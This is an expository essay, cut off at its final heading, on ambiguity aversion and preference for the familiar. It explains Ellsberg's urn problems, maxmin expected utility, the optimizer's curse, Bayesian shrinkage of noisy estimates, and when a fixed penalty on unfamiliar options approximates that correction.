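# Ambiguity aversion and the preference for familiar options as responses to noisy estimates

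## Ambiguity, familiarity and the charge of irrationality

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on known odds rather than unknown ones, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. It is one of several related cautious habits. People stay with the job or insurance plan they already have, investors hold far more of their own country's shares than of any other country's, and many animals hesitate to eat unfamiliar food. Economists and decision theorists have mostly considered these habits mistakes. Much of the case against them rests on a theory of rational choice from the 1940s and 1950s, and without that theory it is hard to say why some of them are mistakes.

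### Expected utility, risk and ambiguity

Take a gamble that pays outcome $x_1$ with probability $p_1$, outcome $x_2$ with probability $p_2$, and so on. A person's utility $u(x)$ is a number for how much they value an outcome. It need not rise in step with money: someone who values a second $100 less than the first will turn down some fair bets, and economists call that person risk-averse. The expected utility of the gamble is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

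$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

On the standard theory, a rational person picks the gamble for which this sum is highest.

Expected utility is easy to apply to a roulette wheel, where anyone can work out the odds, but the odds of a horse race or a new business can't be calculated in the same way. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, got around this by inferring probabilities from people's choices. Someone who would rather have $100 if the grey horse wins than $100 if the bay wins presumably thinks the grey is more likely to win. These probabilities are subjective degrees of belief, and two sensible people can differ over them. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a handbook chapter on the field, sets out Savage's result that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had one utility function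 and one set of probabilities, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. This is true even if they never do the arithmetic.

Risk here means uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair coin, while ambiguity means uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Economists usually credit Frank Knight with drawing a distinction of this sort in 1921. But as Machina and Siniscalchi point out, Knight thought that people without objective odds would form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability, in which case the distinction would not affect how they bet.

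### Ellsberg's two problems

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two situations in which it does make a difference. (Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers ten years later.)

The first problem has two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion nobody tells you. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You draw one ball, and there are four possible bets:

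| Bet | Pays $100 if you draw | Otherwise pays | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from Urn I | red | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Black from Urn I | black | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Red from Urn II | red | $0 | 1/2 |
| Black from Urn II | black | $0 | 1/2 |

Within either urn, most people don't care which colour they bet on. But when asked to choose between the urns, most choose Urn II for a bet on red and also for a bet on black.

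Now try to find the probabilities behind those two answers. Every bet has the same two prizes, so a bet with winning probability $p$ has expected utility $u(0) + p\,[u(100) - u(0)]$. This goes up with $p$ and depends on nothing else about the bet, which means that risk aversion can't explain the choices: however curved the utility function is, the bet with the better chance comes out ahead. So someone who prefers red from Urn II must think

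$$P(\text{red}_{II}) > P(\text{red}_{I}),$$

and if they also prefer black from Urn II, they must think

$$P(\text{black}_{II}) > P(\text{black}_{I}).$$

Adding the two lines gives 1 > 1, because the chances of red and black sum to 1 in each urn. This is impossible, so no beliefs about Urn I can produce both choices.

Ellsberg's second problem uses only one urn and shows which axiom the usual choices violate. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

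| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. The most common answers are A and D, the two bets with known odds. Choosing A over B implies that red is more likely than black. Choosing D over C implies

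$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and once yellow drops out of both sides, black is more likely than red.

These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. A and B both pay $0 on yellow. Raising that shared payment to $100 turns A into C and B into D, so under the principle anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. The principle has considerable intuitive appeal. Suppose you prefer A to B and are now choosing between C and D. If the ball is yellow, both pay $100 and your choice makes no difference. If it isn't yellow, C pays the same as A and D the same as B, so there seems to be no reason to choose D.

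People tend to answer that the yellow balls change how much they know. Adding yellow to a bet on black turns an unknown chance into a known one, because there are sixty black and yellow balls in total. Adding yellow to a bet on red does the opposite.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical bets to colleagues and seminar audiences. He did not run a controlled experiment, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have since confirmed the pattern. Not everyone showed it; a few people preferred the unknown odds both times, and others were indifferent throughout. Ellsberg was impressed that a number of thoughtful people, apparently including Savage, saw the conflict with the axioms and kept their choices anyway. Whether they were entitled to do so has been disputed ever since.

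Ellsberg also observed that many people still preferred to bet on red from Urn II when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they were willing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for known odds. When they could first draw a small sample from Urn I, such as one red ball and one black, they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but still reluctant.

### Choosing by the worst plausible probability

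If one set of probabilities can't reproduce these choices, perhaps several can. That is the idea behind the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. On their account, a person looking at the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, and so keeps a whole set $C$ of them in play. The person then values each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give it:

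$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here $f$ is the option, $s$ is a possible state of the world (such as the colour of the ball), and $f(s)$ is what the option pays in that state. The person picks the option with the highest worst-case value.

The worst-case rule gives the usual answers for the three-colour urn if $100 has a utility of 1, $0 has a utility of 0, and every split of the sixty black and yellow balls counts as plausible. Bet A is worth 1/3 and bet D is worth 2/3 whatever the split. B is worth 0, because its worst case is an urn with no black balls. C is worth 1/3, because its worst case is an urn with no yellow balls, where only the thirty red ones win. The rule therefore selects A over B and D over C. It avoids the contradiction because the person judges B as if there were no black balls and C as if there were no yellow ones, and no urn of this kind could lack both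 colours.

A less extreme set gives the same ranking with smaller gaps. If the person is sure that the urn holds at least 20 balls of each unknown colour, B rises to 2/9 and C to 5/9. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for his. They kept most of the usual axioms but weakened the one that corresponds to the sure-thing principle, so that it applies only when a person mixes two options with something certain. They added an axiom that allows for hedging, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Someone might want to hedge on Urn I, the unknown urn, because an even-chance mixture of the red bet and the black bet wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

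In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) compare rules of this kind with worst-case methods in machine learning. They note that the size of the set reflects both how little the person knows and how cautious they are about not knowing it, so a large set could mean either. This makes the maxmin rule awkward to judge, because choices that fit it are no evidence that a person's caution is in proportion to their ignorance.

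Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule of his own, which keeps the two apart a little better. The person makes a best estimate of an option's expected utility, $est$, finds the worst plausible value, $min$, and weights them by a degree of confidence $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The resulting index can be written two ways:

$$\rho \cdot est + (1-\rho)\cdot min \;=\; est - (1-\rho)(est - min)$$

The right-hand side subtracts an ambiguity penalty from the best estimate because the option is poorly understood. For bet B, the best estimate is 1/3 and the worst case is 0, so with confidence of 1/4 the index is 1/12. If a sample from the urn raises confidence to 3/4, the index rises to 1/4, close to the 1/3 that bet A is worth. A person following this rule gives the worst case some weight without expecting it, and gives it less weight as information comes in.

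Ellsberg argued that, outside urn experiments, the rule will tend to favour carrying on as before. The results of what a person already does are usually fairly well understood, even when they are risky, whereas the results of an innovation are often very hard to estimate. He added that people may be wrongly confident in the familiar course because they have overlooked some way it could go wrong.

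### Status quo preference, neophobia and home bias

Status quo preference is the tendency to keep the current state of affairs, or stick with a previous decision, when alternatives are available. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, called it a bias because under the standard theory only the features a person cares about should affect a choice, and "this is what you have now" is merely a label. They gave questionnaires to 486 students. In one question, some students read that they had inherited money and had to choose among four investments. Others read about the same four investments but were told that they had inherited a portfolio already largely in one of them, with negligible taxes and fees for switching. Across the questions, students were more likely to choose an option when the wording presented it as the existing one. Extrapolating from their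 results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that a candidate who would get half the vote in an open contest would get 59% as the incumbent. The inheritance question described the prospects of all four investments in the same terms, so in that case at least, students had no better understanding of the existing holding than of the alternatives.

Neophobia is an animal's avoidance of new foods, objects or places. It looks like an error because an animal that refuses a safe and nourishing food misses a meal and, if it keeps refusing, never learns that the food was safe.

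Home bias is the habit of holding far more domestic or local assets than a diversified portfolio would contain. The complaint, as described by Cooper, Sercu and Vanpée (2013) in *The Equity Home Bias Puzzle*, is that investors could cut their risk significantly by investing more abroad. French and Poterba (1991), in *Investor Diversification and International Equity Markets*, asked what beliefs would justify investors' portfolios. Using a simple model of investor preferences, they found that people in each country would have to expect their own stock market to beat the others by several percentage points. These expectations can't all be right. French and Poterba also concluded that the pattern came from investors' choices rather than institutional barriers.

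Some economists have modelled several of these habits as the result of a single disposition. In *Fear of the Unknown*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2011) assumed that people focus on the bad scenarios when they consider leaving the status quo, much as someone following the maxmin rule would. From that assumption they derived portfolios with too little diversification and a tilt towards home and local shares. Their model shows that a common cause could produce these patterns, but it does not establish whether that cause is a fault.

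### Coherence and performance

Critics who call a choice irrational can mean two different things. They may be applying a standard of coherence, under which a choice is irrational if the person's preferences are inconsistent with one another. Savage's axioms are one precise version of this standard. Or they may be applying a standard of performance, under which a choice is irrational if it follows a rule that yields poor results over many choices in the kind of environment the person faces.

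The complaints above are of two kinds. The complaint against Ellsberg's bettors, and against people whose choice changes when a label moves from one option to another, is that they are incoherent. The complaint against the neophobic animal and the undiversified investor is mainly that they end up worse off than they could have.

A person can pass either test, coherence or performance, and fail the other. Someone who is certain that every wild mushroom is edible will get poor results but may still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, which require beliefs and choices to be consistent but don't require the beliefs to be true. A rough rule that occasionally breaks an axiom might also serve its user well. Ellsberg cautiously made a similar point when he wrote that he saw no obvious reason to think his bettors would do worse in the long run than if they conformed to the axioms, though he had no evidence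 that they would do better. Performance, unlike coherence, also depends on the surroundings. A rule that pays off where most novelties are overpriced could be costly where most of them are bargains.

Avoiding unfamiliar options can be coherent. A diner who skips a new restaurant because most new restaurants have been disappointing is acting on an ordinary belief. Showing that someone has broken the axioms requires a pair of choices like Ellsberg's, which imply contradictory probabilities.

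The defence of these cautious habits is that, over many choices, they may serve an agent better than taking its estimates at face value. An agent seldom knows what its options are really worth and has to rely on noisy estimates, each equal to the option's true value plus a random error. If it always takes the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose options whose errors happened to be positive (the optimizer's curse), and large positive errors are most common among the options it understands least. Marking down unfamiliar options, or favouring tested ones, may therefore undo part of the overvaluation.

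## Why the best-looking option is often the least understood one

Suppose a company has to choose one of three projects, and its analysts estimate what each is worth. The estimates contain errors but no bias, meaning that if the analysts could repeat their work many times, their estimates for each project would average out to its true value. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, that project will be worth less than its estimate, even though the analysts' estimates for each project are unbiased.

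*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. An option can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be large and positive, and usually both contribute.

### How much disappointment to expect

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is therefore the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. The expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, is also 0.85. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that were $1 million, a company that chose the highest estimate should expect to fall short of it by $850,000.

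The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives a figure of around 2 for thirty options.

The general proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

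$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $i^*$, and the second because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. The last quantity is the error in the estimate of one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the disappointment on the left must average zero or more. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow bell curves or be equal in size.

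Options with identical values are an extreme case, since no amount of analysis could tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also tried three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, with the same errors as before. They got some of the results wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, explained that their simulation had contained an error and supplied new figures:

| Gap between options ($\Delta$) | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
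|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The curse still fades as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the first version implied. With a gap of 1, the company chooses the best project almost three times in four and should still expect to be disappointed by more than half a standard deviation. (The old figures remain in circulation. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, reproduce them.)

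Shared errors weaken the effect. Suppose two options have the same true value, each estimate is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low, and we choose the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is $5 too high on average. If the errors always match, perhaps because both estimates rely on the same guess about the price of oil, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and there is no disappointment on average.

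### Earlier and parallel discoveries

Others noticed the problem before Smith and Winkler. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a closely related one. As Thaler (1988) recounts, they considered an auction in which several companies bid for the same drilling rights, each relying on its own experts' estimate. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to win and to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. In corporate finance, Rasmusen (1992) credits Brown with observing in 1974 that the forecasts for projects a firm has adopted will look too optimistic, because the firm rejects the projects with low forecasts. In 1984, Harrison and March studied the gap between what decision-makers expect and what they get, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term for it, "postdecision surprise".

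In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman described a similar analysis that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had published in 2007, working independently of Smith and Winkler. The 2007 analysis used a decision tree in which a person first learns which of several situations they are in and then chooses between two options. Someone who values the whole tree by taking the higher estimate at every branch will value it too highly. Gelman stressed that this person's decisions aren't necessarily bad, even though their forecasts are too optimistic.

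In the examples so far, every option's estimate has had the same amount of noise. If that were always so, the curse would be a problem for budgeting but would do little to defend caution about unfamiliar options, because the company should lower its forecast and still choose the same project.

### When some options are noisier than others

Suppose a familiar option and an unfamiliar one are each worth exactly 50. The errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 2 for the familiar option and 15 for the unfamiliar one. Each option has the higher estimate half the time, so with only these two options, the extra noise doesn't make the unfamiliar one more likely to look better.

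The two kinds of win are very different, though. For two options of equal value, the average overestimate of option $i$ on the occasions when it wins is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two errors. When the familiar option wins, its estimate is about 0.2 too high. When the unfamiliar option wins, its estimate is about 11.9 too high. Nearly all the difference between the two estimates comes from the unfamiliar option's error, so a win for the unfamiliar option mostly shows that this error was positive. A win for the familiar option mostly shows that the unfamiliar one had bad luck.

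If two equally good options have normal errors of different sizes, each comes top half the time. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014) proved in *Leading the Field* that with three or more such options, the noisiest is the most likely to come top, the second noisiest is the next most likely, and so on. By their formula, one unfamiliar option from the example above wins 47% of the time against two familiar ones, which each win a little over 26%. The unfamiliar option's estimate usually lies well above both of the others or well below both, so it comes top nearly half the time.

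Evans and colleagues apply this to school league tables. A small school's average score depends on few pupils, so it varies more by chance. This helps explain why small schools are common among those with the highest averages. They are also common among those with the lowest, but someone looking for the best school won't look at those.

The effect is much stronger with more options. Suppose there are ten familiar options and ten unfamiliar ones, all still worth 50. The best familiar estimate is typically about 53. Each unfamiliar estimate has a 58% chance of falling below that, but the chance that all ten do is less than 1%. So the option with the highest estimate is unfamiliar more than 99 times in 100, and its estimate is about 23 points too high on average. An agent that picks the best-looking option from a large set will therefore almost always choose one it understands poorly, even if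 the unfamiliar options are no better than the familiar ones.

### Shrinkage

So far, the agent has lost nothing by its choice, because every option was worth the same. To see when it does lose something, suppose the true values vary. Before examining any particular option, the agent has a belief about the values of options of this kind, called a prior. The prior is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The agent then gets an estimate $V$, equal to the option's true value $\mu$ plus a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

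By Bayes' rule, the probability density of each possible true value, given the estimate, is proportional to its density under the prior multiplied by the density of the error it would imply:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the combined exponent to zero gives

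$$\frac{\mu-m}{\tau^2}=\frac{V-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

and solving for $\mu$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\mu=m+\alpha\,(V-m),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\tau)^2}$$

In shrinkage, the agent starts at the prior mean and moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new estimate. With no noise, $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent accepts the estimate unchanged. As the noise grows, $\alpha$ falls towards 0 and the agent stays closer to the prior mean. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by their corrected estimates, an attitude they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

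Now suppose the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors are still 2 and 15. The familiar option has an estimate of 60 and the unfamiliar one an estimate of 70.

| Option | Error | Weight on the estimate ($\alpha$) | Estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.96 | 60 | 59.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 15 | 0.31 | 70 | 56.2 |

The unfamiliar option's estimate was 10 points higher, but the familiar option has an expected value 3.4 points higher and about a two-in-three chance of being better. The unfamiliar option would need an estimate above 81 to have the higher expected value.

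Shrinkage also raises low estimates. An unfamiliar option with an estimate of 30 rises to 43.8, which puts it ahead of a familiar option with an estimate of 40. A rule that simply subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity cannot raise an estimate. An agent that shrinks its estimates doesn't dislike uncertainty itself, so it is indifferent between a familiar and an unfamiliar option with the same corrected estimate.

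An estimate can be unbiased and still need correcting. The original estimates are unbiased in the sense that repeated estimates of an option worth 56 will average 56. But when the agent chooses, it knows only the estimate, not the true value. Among all the unfamiliar options with an estimate of 70, the average true value is 56.2, because options worth about 50 are common and some of them are overestimated by chance. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the corrected estimates might suffer from the same problem. They don't if the prior and the noise levels are right, because options with a given corrected estimate are then worth that much on average. An agent can therefore pick the option with the highest corrected estimate without expecting to be disappointed.

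The agent also gets better options by choosing among familiar ones. Suppose the true values of ten familiar and ten unfamiliar options all come from the same prior. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar options averages about 78, but the option with that estimate is worth only 58.5 on average. The highest estimate among the familiar options averages about 66, and that option is worth 65.1 on average. An agent that considered only the familiar options would therefore do better than one that considered only the unfamiliar ones. The options in both groups are equally good on average, but the agent is much better at identifying the good ones in the familiar group.

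The blogger titotal found the same thing in a simulation of charity rankings, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). The charities' true effects all came from a single distribution, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for "speculative" charities as for "grounded" ones. Choosing the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average as choosing the highest estimate overall.

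### When correction leaves the ranking alone

None of this follows from the optimizer's curse by itself. If all options have the same noise and prior, they also share the same $\alpha$ and $m$, so the corrected estimate is an increasing linear function of the original one and the ranking doesn't change. For example, two unfamiliar options with estimates of 60 and 70 have corrected estimates of 53.1 and 56.2. An agent that chose the second option expecting 70 will be disappointed by nearly 14 points on average, but it was still right to choose that option.

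So Gelman's remark about over-optimistic forecasts and good decisions applies when the evidence for every option is equally strong. Often, though, the evidence is stronger for some options than for others. The highest estimates are then inflated by different amounts, and correcting them moves the agent towards options with better evidence. Someone who invokes the curse to reject an option therefore has to show that its estimate is noisier than those of its rivals, or that the option comes from a less promising class, not just that estimates in general are unreliable.

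A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave an example in which the correction changes the decision. There are ten boxes of gold coins. Each label gives the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls, and also gives the number of sides on the dice. One box is labeled 50 and used one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine used twenty-sided dice, and the highest label among them is 60. Each of those nine holds 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 would get five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

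Different priors can also change a ranking, even with equal noise. Suppose two options both have errors of 15, but the first belongs to a class that averages 50 and the second to a class that averages 30, and both classes have a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 68 for the first becomes 55.5, and an estimate of 70 for the second becomes 42.3.

The weight $\alpha$ depends on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\tau$, so the defence of caution depends on how much true values vary as well as on how noisy the estimates are. If unfamiliar options had errors of 15 but true values with a standard deviation of 75, their weight would be 0.96, the same as for the familiar option above. In a field where most new ideas are worthless and a few are extremely valuable, even a rough estimate may deserve to be taken nearly at face value if it is very high.

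People who have the correct formula may still want different things from a correction. A company's finance department wants an accurate forecast for the project the company has chosen, while the people choosing want the best project. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment in randomized experiments, distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse from regret and shows that the best correction depends on which of the three the decision-maker wants to reduce.

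### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior mean, a prior standard deviation and a noise level for each option, and an agent may know none of these for an unfamiliar one. Ben-Haim raises this as the main problem with Smith and Winkler's solution. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that the choice of example can settle the result in advance. If all the plans look equally good beforehand, an analyst who relies on formal estimates will always beat an executive who favours plans that seemed promising from the start. But one could just as easily assume that the plans differ widely in value and the formal analysis always gives an estimate of zero, in which case the executive would always win.

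Sometimes a player can work out the prior from the estimates themselves. The nine noisy boxes had labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. These average 48.6 and have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so the boxes' contents can't differ much. With 48.6 as the prior mean and the remaining 5 as the prior variance, the formula gives a weight of 0.07 and cuts the label of 60 to 49.4, just below the certain 50. A player who didn't know about the 45 coins could have worked this out, although the result is fragile with only nine boxes.

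Most real choices don't come with such a set of comparable estimates. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this problem in a 2011 blog post. He accepted that rough estimates of a charity's value need adjusting towards a prior, but thought that people could rarely do this well with an explicit calculation, and that those who tried usually adjusted too little. GiveWell preferred to recommend charities with strong evidence of doing a lot of good over charities with weak evidence of doing far more. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) instead proposes doing without the prior and subtracting from each estimate an amount that depends only on its noise.

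## When a penalty on unfamiliar options approximates Bayesian correction

Subtracting a fixed amount from the estimate of any option the agent understands poorly is a simpler way to allow for ignorance than shrinkage, because it requires only a sense of which options those are. In some situations this penalty provides most of the benefit of shrinkage, and in others it does worse than taking the estimates at face value, depending mostly on how good the familiar alternative is.

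### The ideal penalty

Go back to the example in which true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors have standard deviations of 2 for the familiar option and 15 for the unfamiliar one. Write $F$ and $U$ for the two estimates. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the expected number of points, should take the unfamiliar option when its corrected estimate is higher:

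$$50+0.308\,(U-50)\;>\;50+0.962\,(F-50)$$

Subtracting 50 from both sides and dividing by 0.308 gives $U-50>3.125\,(F-50)$ (using the unrounded weights), or

$$U\;>\;F+2.125\,(F-50).$$

The last term is the ideal penalty, the number of points by which the unfamiliar estimate has to exceed the familiar one. The multiplier of 2.125 is the difference between the two error variances (225 − 4) divided by the variance of the familiar estimates (100 + 4), so it grows as the unfamiliar estimate gets noisier.

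| Familiar estimate | Ideal penalty on the unfamiliar option | Unfamiliar estimate needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −21 (a bonus) | 19 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 21 | 81 |
| 70 | 43 | 113 |

The right penalty on an unfamiliar option depends on how good the familiar one looks. It is zero when the familiar option looks average and becomes a bonus when the familiar option looks worse than average. A diner whose usual restaurant is bad should be willing to try almost anywhere else, because a place they know little about is probably about average.

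Ambiguity aversion leads to the wrong choice here. If the familiar option has an estimate of 40 and the unfamiliar one 35, the corrected estimates are 40.4 and 45.4, so shrinkage favors the unfamiliar option. An agent that subtracts a penalty for ambiguity will pick the familiar one, whatever the size of the penalty, and lose 5 points on average. An agent that took the estimates at face value would make the same mistake. But if the unfamiliar estimate were 42, the face-value agent would choose correctly, while an agent with any penalty above 2 would pick the familiar option and lose about 7 points on average.

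### One penalty for every choice

Suppose the agent can't adjust its penalty to the familiar estimate and has to use the same penalty $k$ every time. Raising $k$ slightly changes only the close calls, in which the unfamiliar option's lead is almost exactly $k$, and in those it switches the agent to the familiar option. The switch is worth making if the familiar option is better on average in those cases. The best $k$ is therefore the one at which the two options are equally good on average in close calls, which works out as

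$$k=2.125\times\big(\text{average familiar estimate in close calls}-50\big).$$

In other words, the best fixed penalty is the average of the ideal penalties over the close calls.

When one familiar and one unfamiliar option are drawn from the same prior, that average is zero. Equal estimates are as likely to be high as low, so the familiar estimate in these cases averages 50. The penalties that would be right at high estimates therefore cancel the bonuses that would be right at low ones.

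An agent that takes both estimates at face value ends up with an option worth 53.9 on average. A fixed penalty of 10 on the unfamiliar option lowers that average to 53.4, and a penalty of 21, which is ideal when the familiar estimate is 60, lowers it to 52.3. Shrinkage raises the average to 54.5. No fixed penalty improves on taking the estimates at face value, even though the optimizer's curse affects these choices.

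Competition among unfamiliar options changes this. If one familiar option faces ten unfamiliar ones, the highest unfamiliar estimate averages about 78. The familiar option comes close to that only when its own estimate is high, and in those cases it is usually right to penalize the unfamiliar option. The best fixed penalty is now about 14. The agent averages 58.9 when it takes estimates at face value, 59.4 with the penalty and 59.7 with shrinkage, so the penalty provides about two-thirds of the improvement that shrinkage does.

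A penalty is also justified when familiar options are better on average. Suppose they average 60 and unfamiliar ones average 50, with the same spread as before. An agent that takes estimates at face value ignores this difference, and a fixed penalty partly corrects for it.

| Options | Best fixed penalty for a risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|
| One familiar, one unfamiliar, same prior | 0 |
| One familiar, two unfamiliar, same prior | 4 |
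| One familiar, ten unfamiliar, same prior | 14 |
| Ten familiar, ten unfamiliar, same prior | 26 |
| One of each, familiar class averaging 10 points more | 11 |

### Compte and Postlewaite's cautious agent

In *Cautiousness*, Compte and Postlewaite (2012) work out a version of this argument for an agent that may also be risk-averse. The agent chooses between option $a$, whose value it knows exactly, and option $b$, which it estimates with error. It doesn't know how values and errors are distributed, so it can't apply Bayes' rule. It can only either take the estimate of $b$ at face value or first subtract a small fixed amount. Compte and Postlewaite assume that the agent can tell, perhaps from experience, which of these two rules works better across the choices it faces, but they leave open how it finds out.

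In their model the agent's utility from an outcome $x$ is $-e^{-\lambda x}$, where $\lambda$ measures risk aversion and a value near zero means risk neutrality. Values and errors are normally distributed. The penalty that would be best, if the agent could choose any fixed amount, is then

$$k^*=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{2}\left(\lambda+\frac{2d}{\sigma_\delta^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error, $d$ is the average amount by which the known option is better, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the true gap between the options. Subtracting a given small amount beats taking the estimate at face value once the noise is large enough for $k^*$ to reach that amount.

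The two sources of caution in the formula are the average difference between the options ($d$) and the agent's risk aversion ($\lambda$). Noise multiplies their combined effect. If the options are equally good on average ($d=0$) and the agent is risk-neutral ($\lambda=0$), the best penalty is zero however bad the estimates are. So Compte and Postlewaite's result needs risk aversion when neither option has the advantage on average. In their earlier sketch of the model, in *Plausible theories of behavior* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2011), the agent likewise learns to be cautious from large errors combined with risk aversion.

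Suppose someone would give up 2 points to avoid a gamble with a standard deviation of 10, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.04. Their familiar option is always worth exactly 50, and the unfamiliar one has a prior mean of 50 and an error of 15. The best penalty is then 0.04 × 225 / 2, or 4.5 points, which is much smaller than the penalties that competition among many options can justify.

Even this much depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Compte and Postlewaite take the gap between the options to be independent of the known option's value. That fits a default that is always worth about the same, but it doesn't fit the running example, where both values vary and come independently from one prior. There, risk aversion doesn't justify a fixed penalty either. When the two estimates are equal, the error is as likely to be positive as negative, and over many such occasions the true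 values of the two options have the same distribution. A risk-averse agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. (Risk aversion does raise the ideal penalty at each familiar value. But it also makes the agent care most about the occasions when the familiar option is poor, which are the ones that call for a bonus, and the two effects cancel.)

Compte and Postlewaite's agent also has to know which option is harder to evaluate. If it labelled options "easy" and "hard" at random, taking estimates at face value would be best. They suggest that people go by clues such as vagueness and complexity. On this view, someone who avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn may be using a habit that works well across many choices, because vague descriptions usually go with larger errors. Risk aversion can't explain the urn choices directly, so the habit would have to come from elsewhere. Compte and Postlewaite accept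 that a person who was certain of making no estimation error in the present case wouldn't need it. Whether people respond to complexity in this way is disputed. De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, in *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, argue that people undervalue complex options in a way that no combination of beliefs and expected utility can explain.

In an extension of the model, each option has present consequences that are easy to assess and future ones that are hard to assess. The cautious rule gives less weight to the estimated difference in future consequences instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If the estimates are noisy enough, even a risk-neutral agent who favours neither option does better by following this rule, because it is a crude form of shrinkage. Scaling a difference down pulls it towards zero from either side, so it can help the less familiar prospect as well as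 hurt it. If an agent can use only one simple rule, a discount proportional to the estimate's distance from some normal level is often better than a flat deduction.

### Biased perception as a correction

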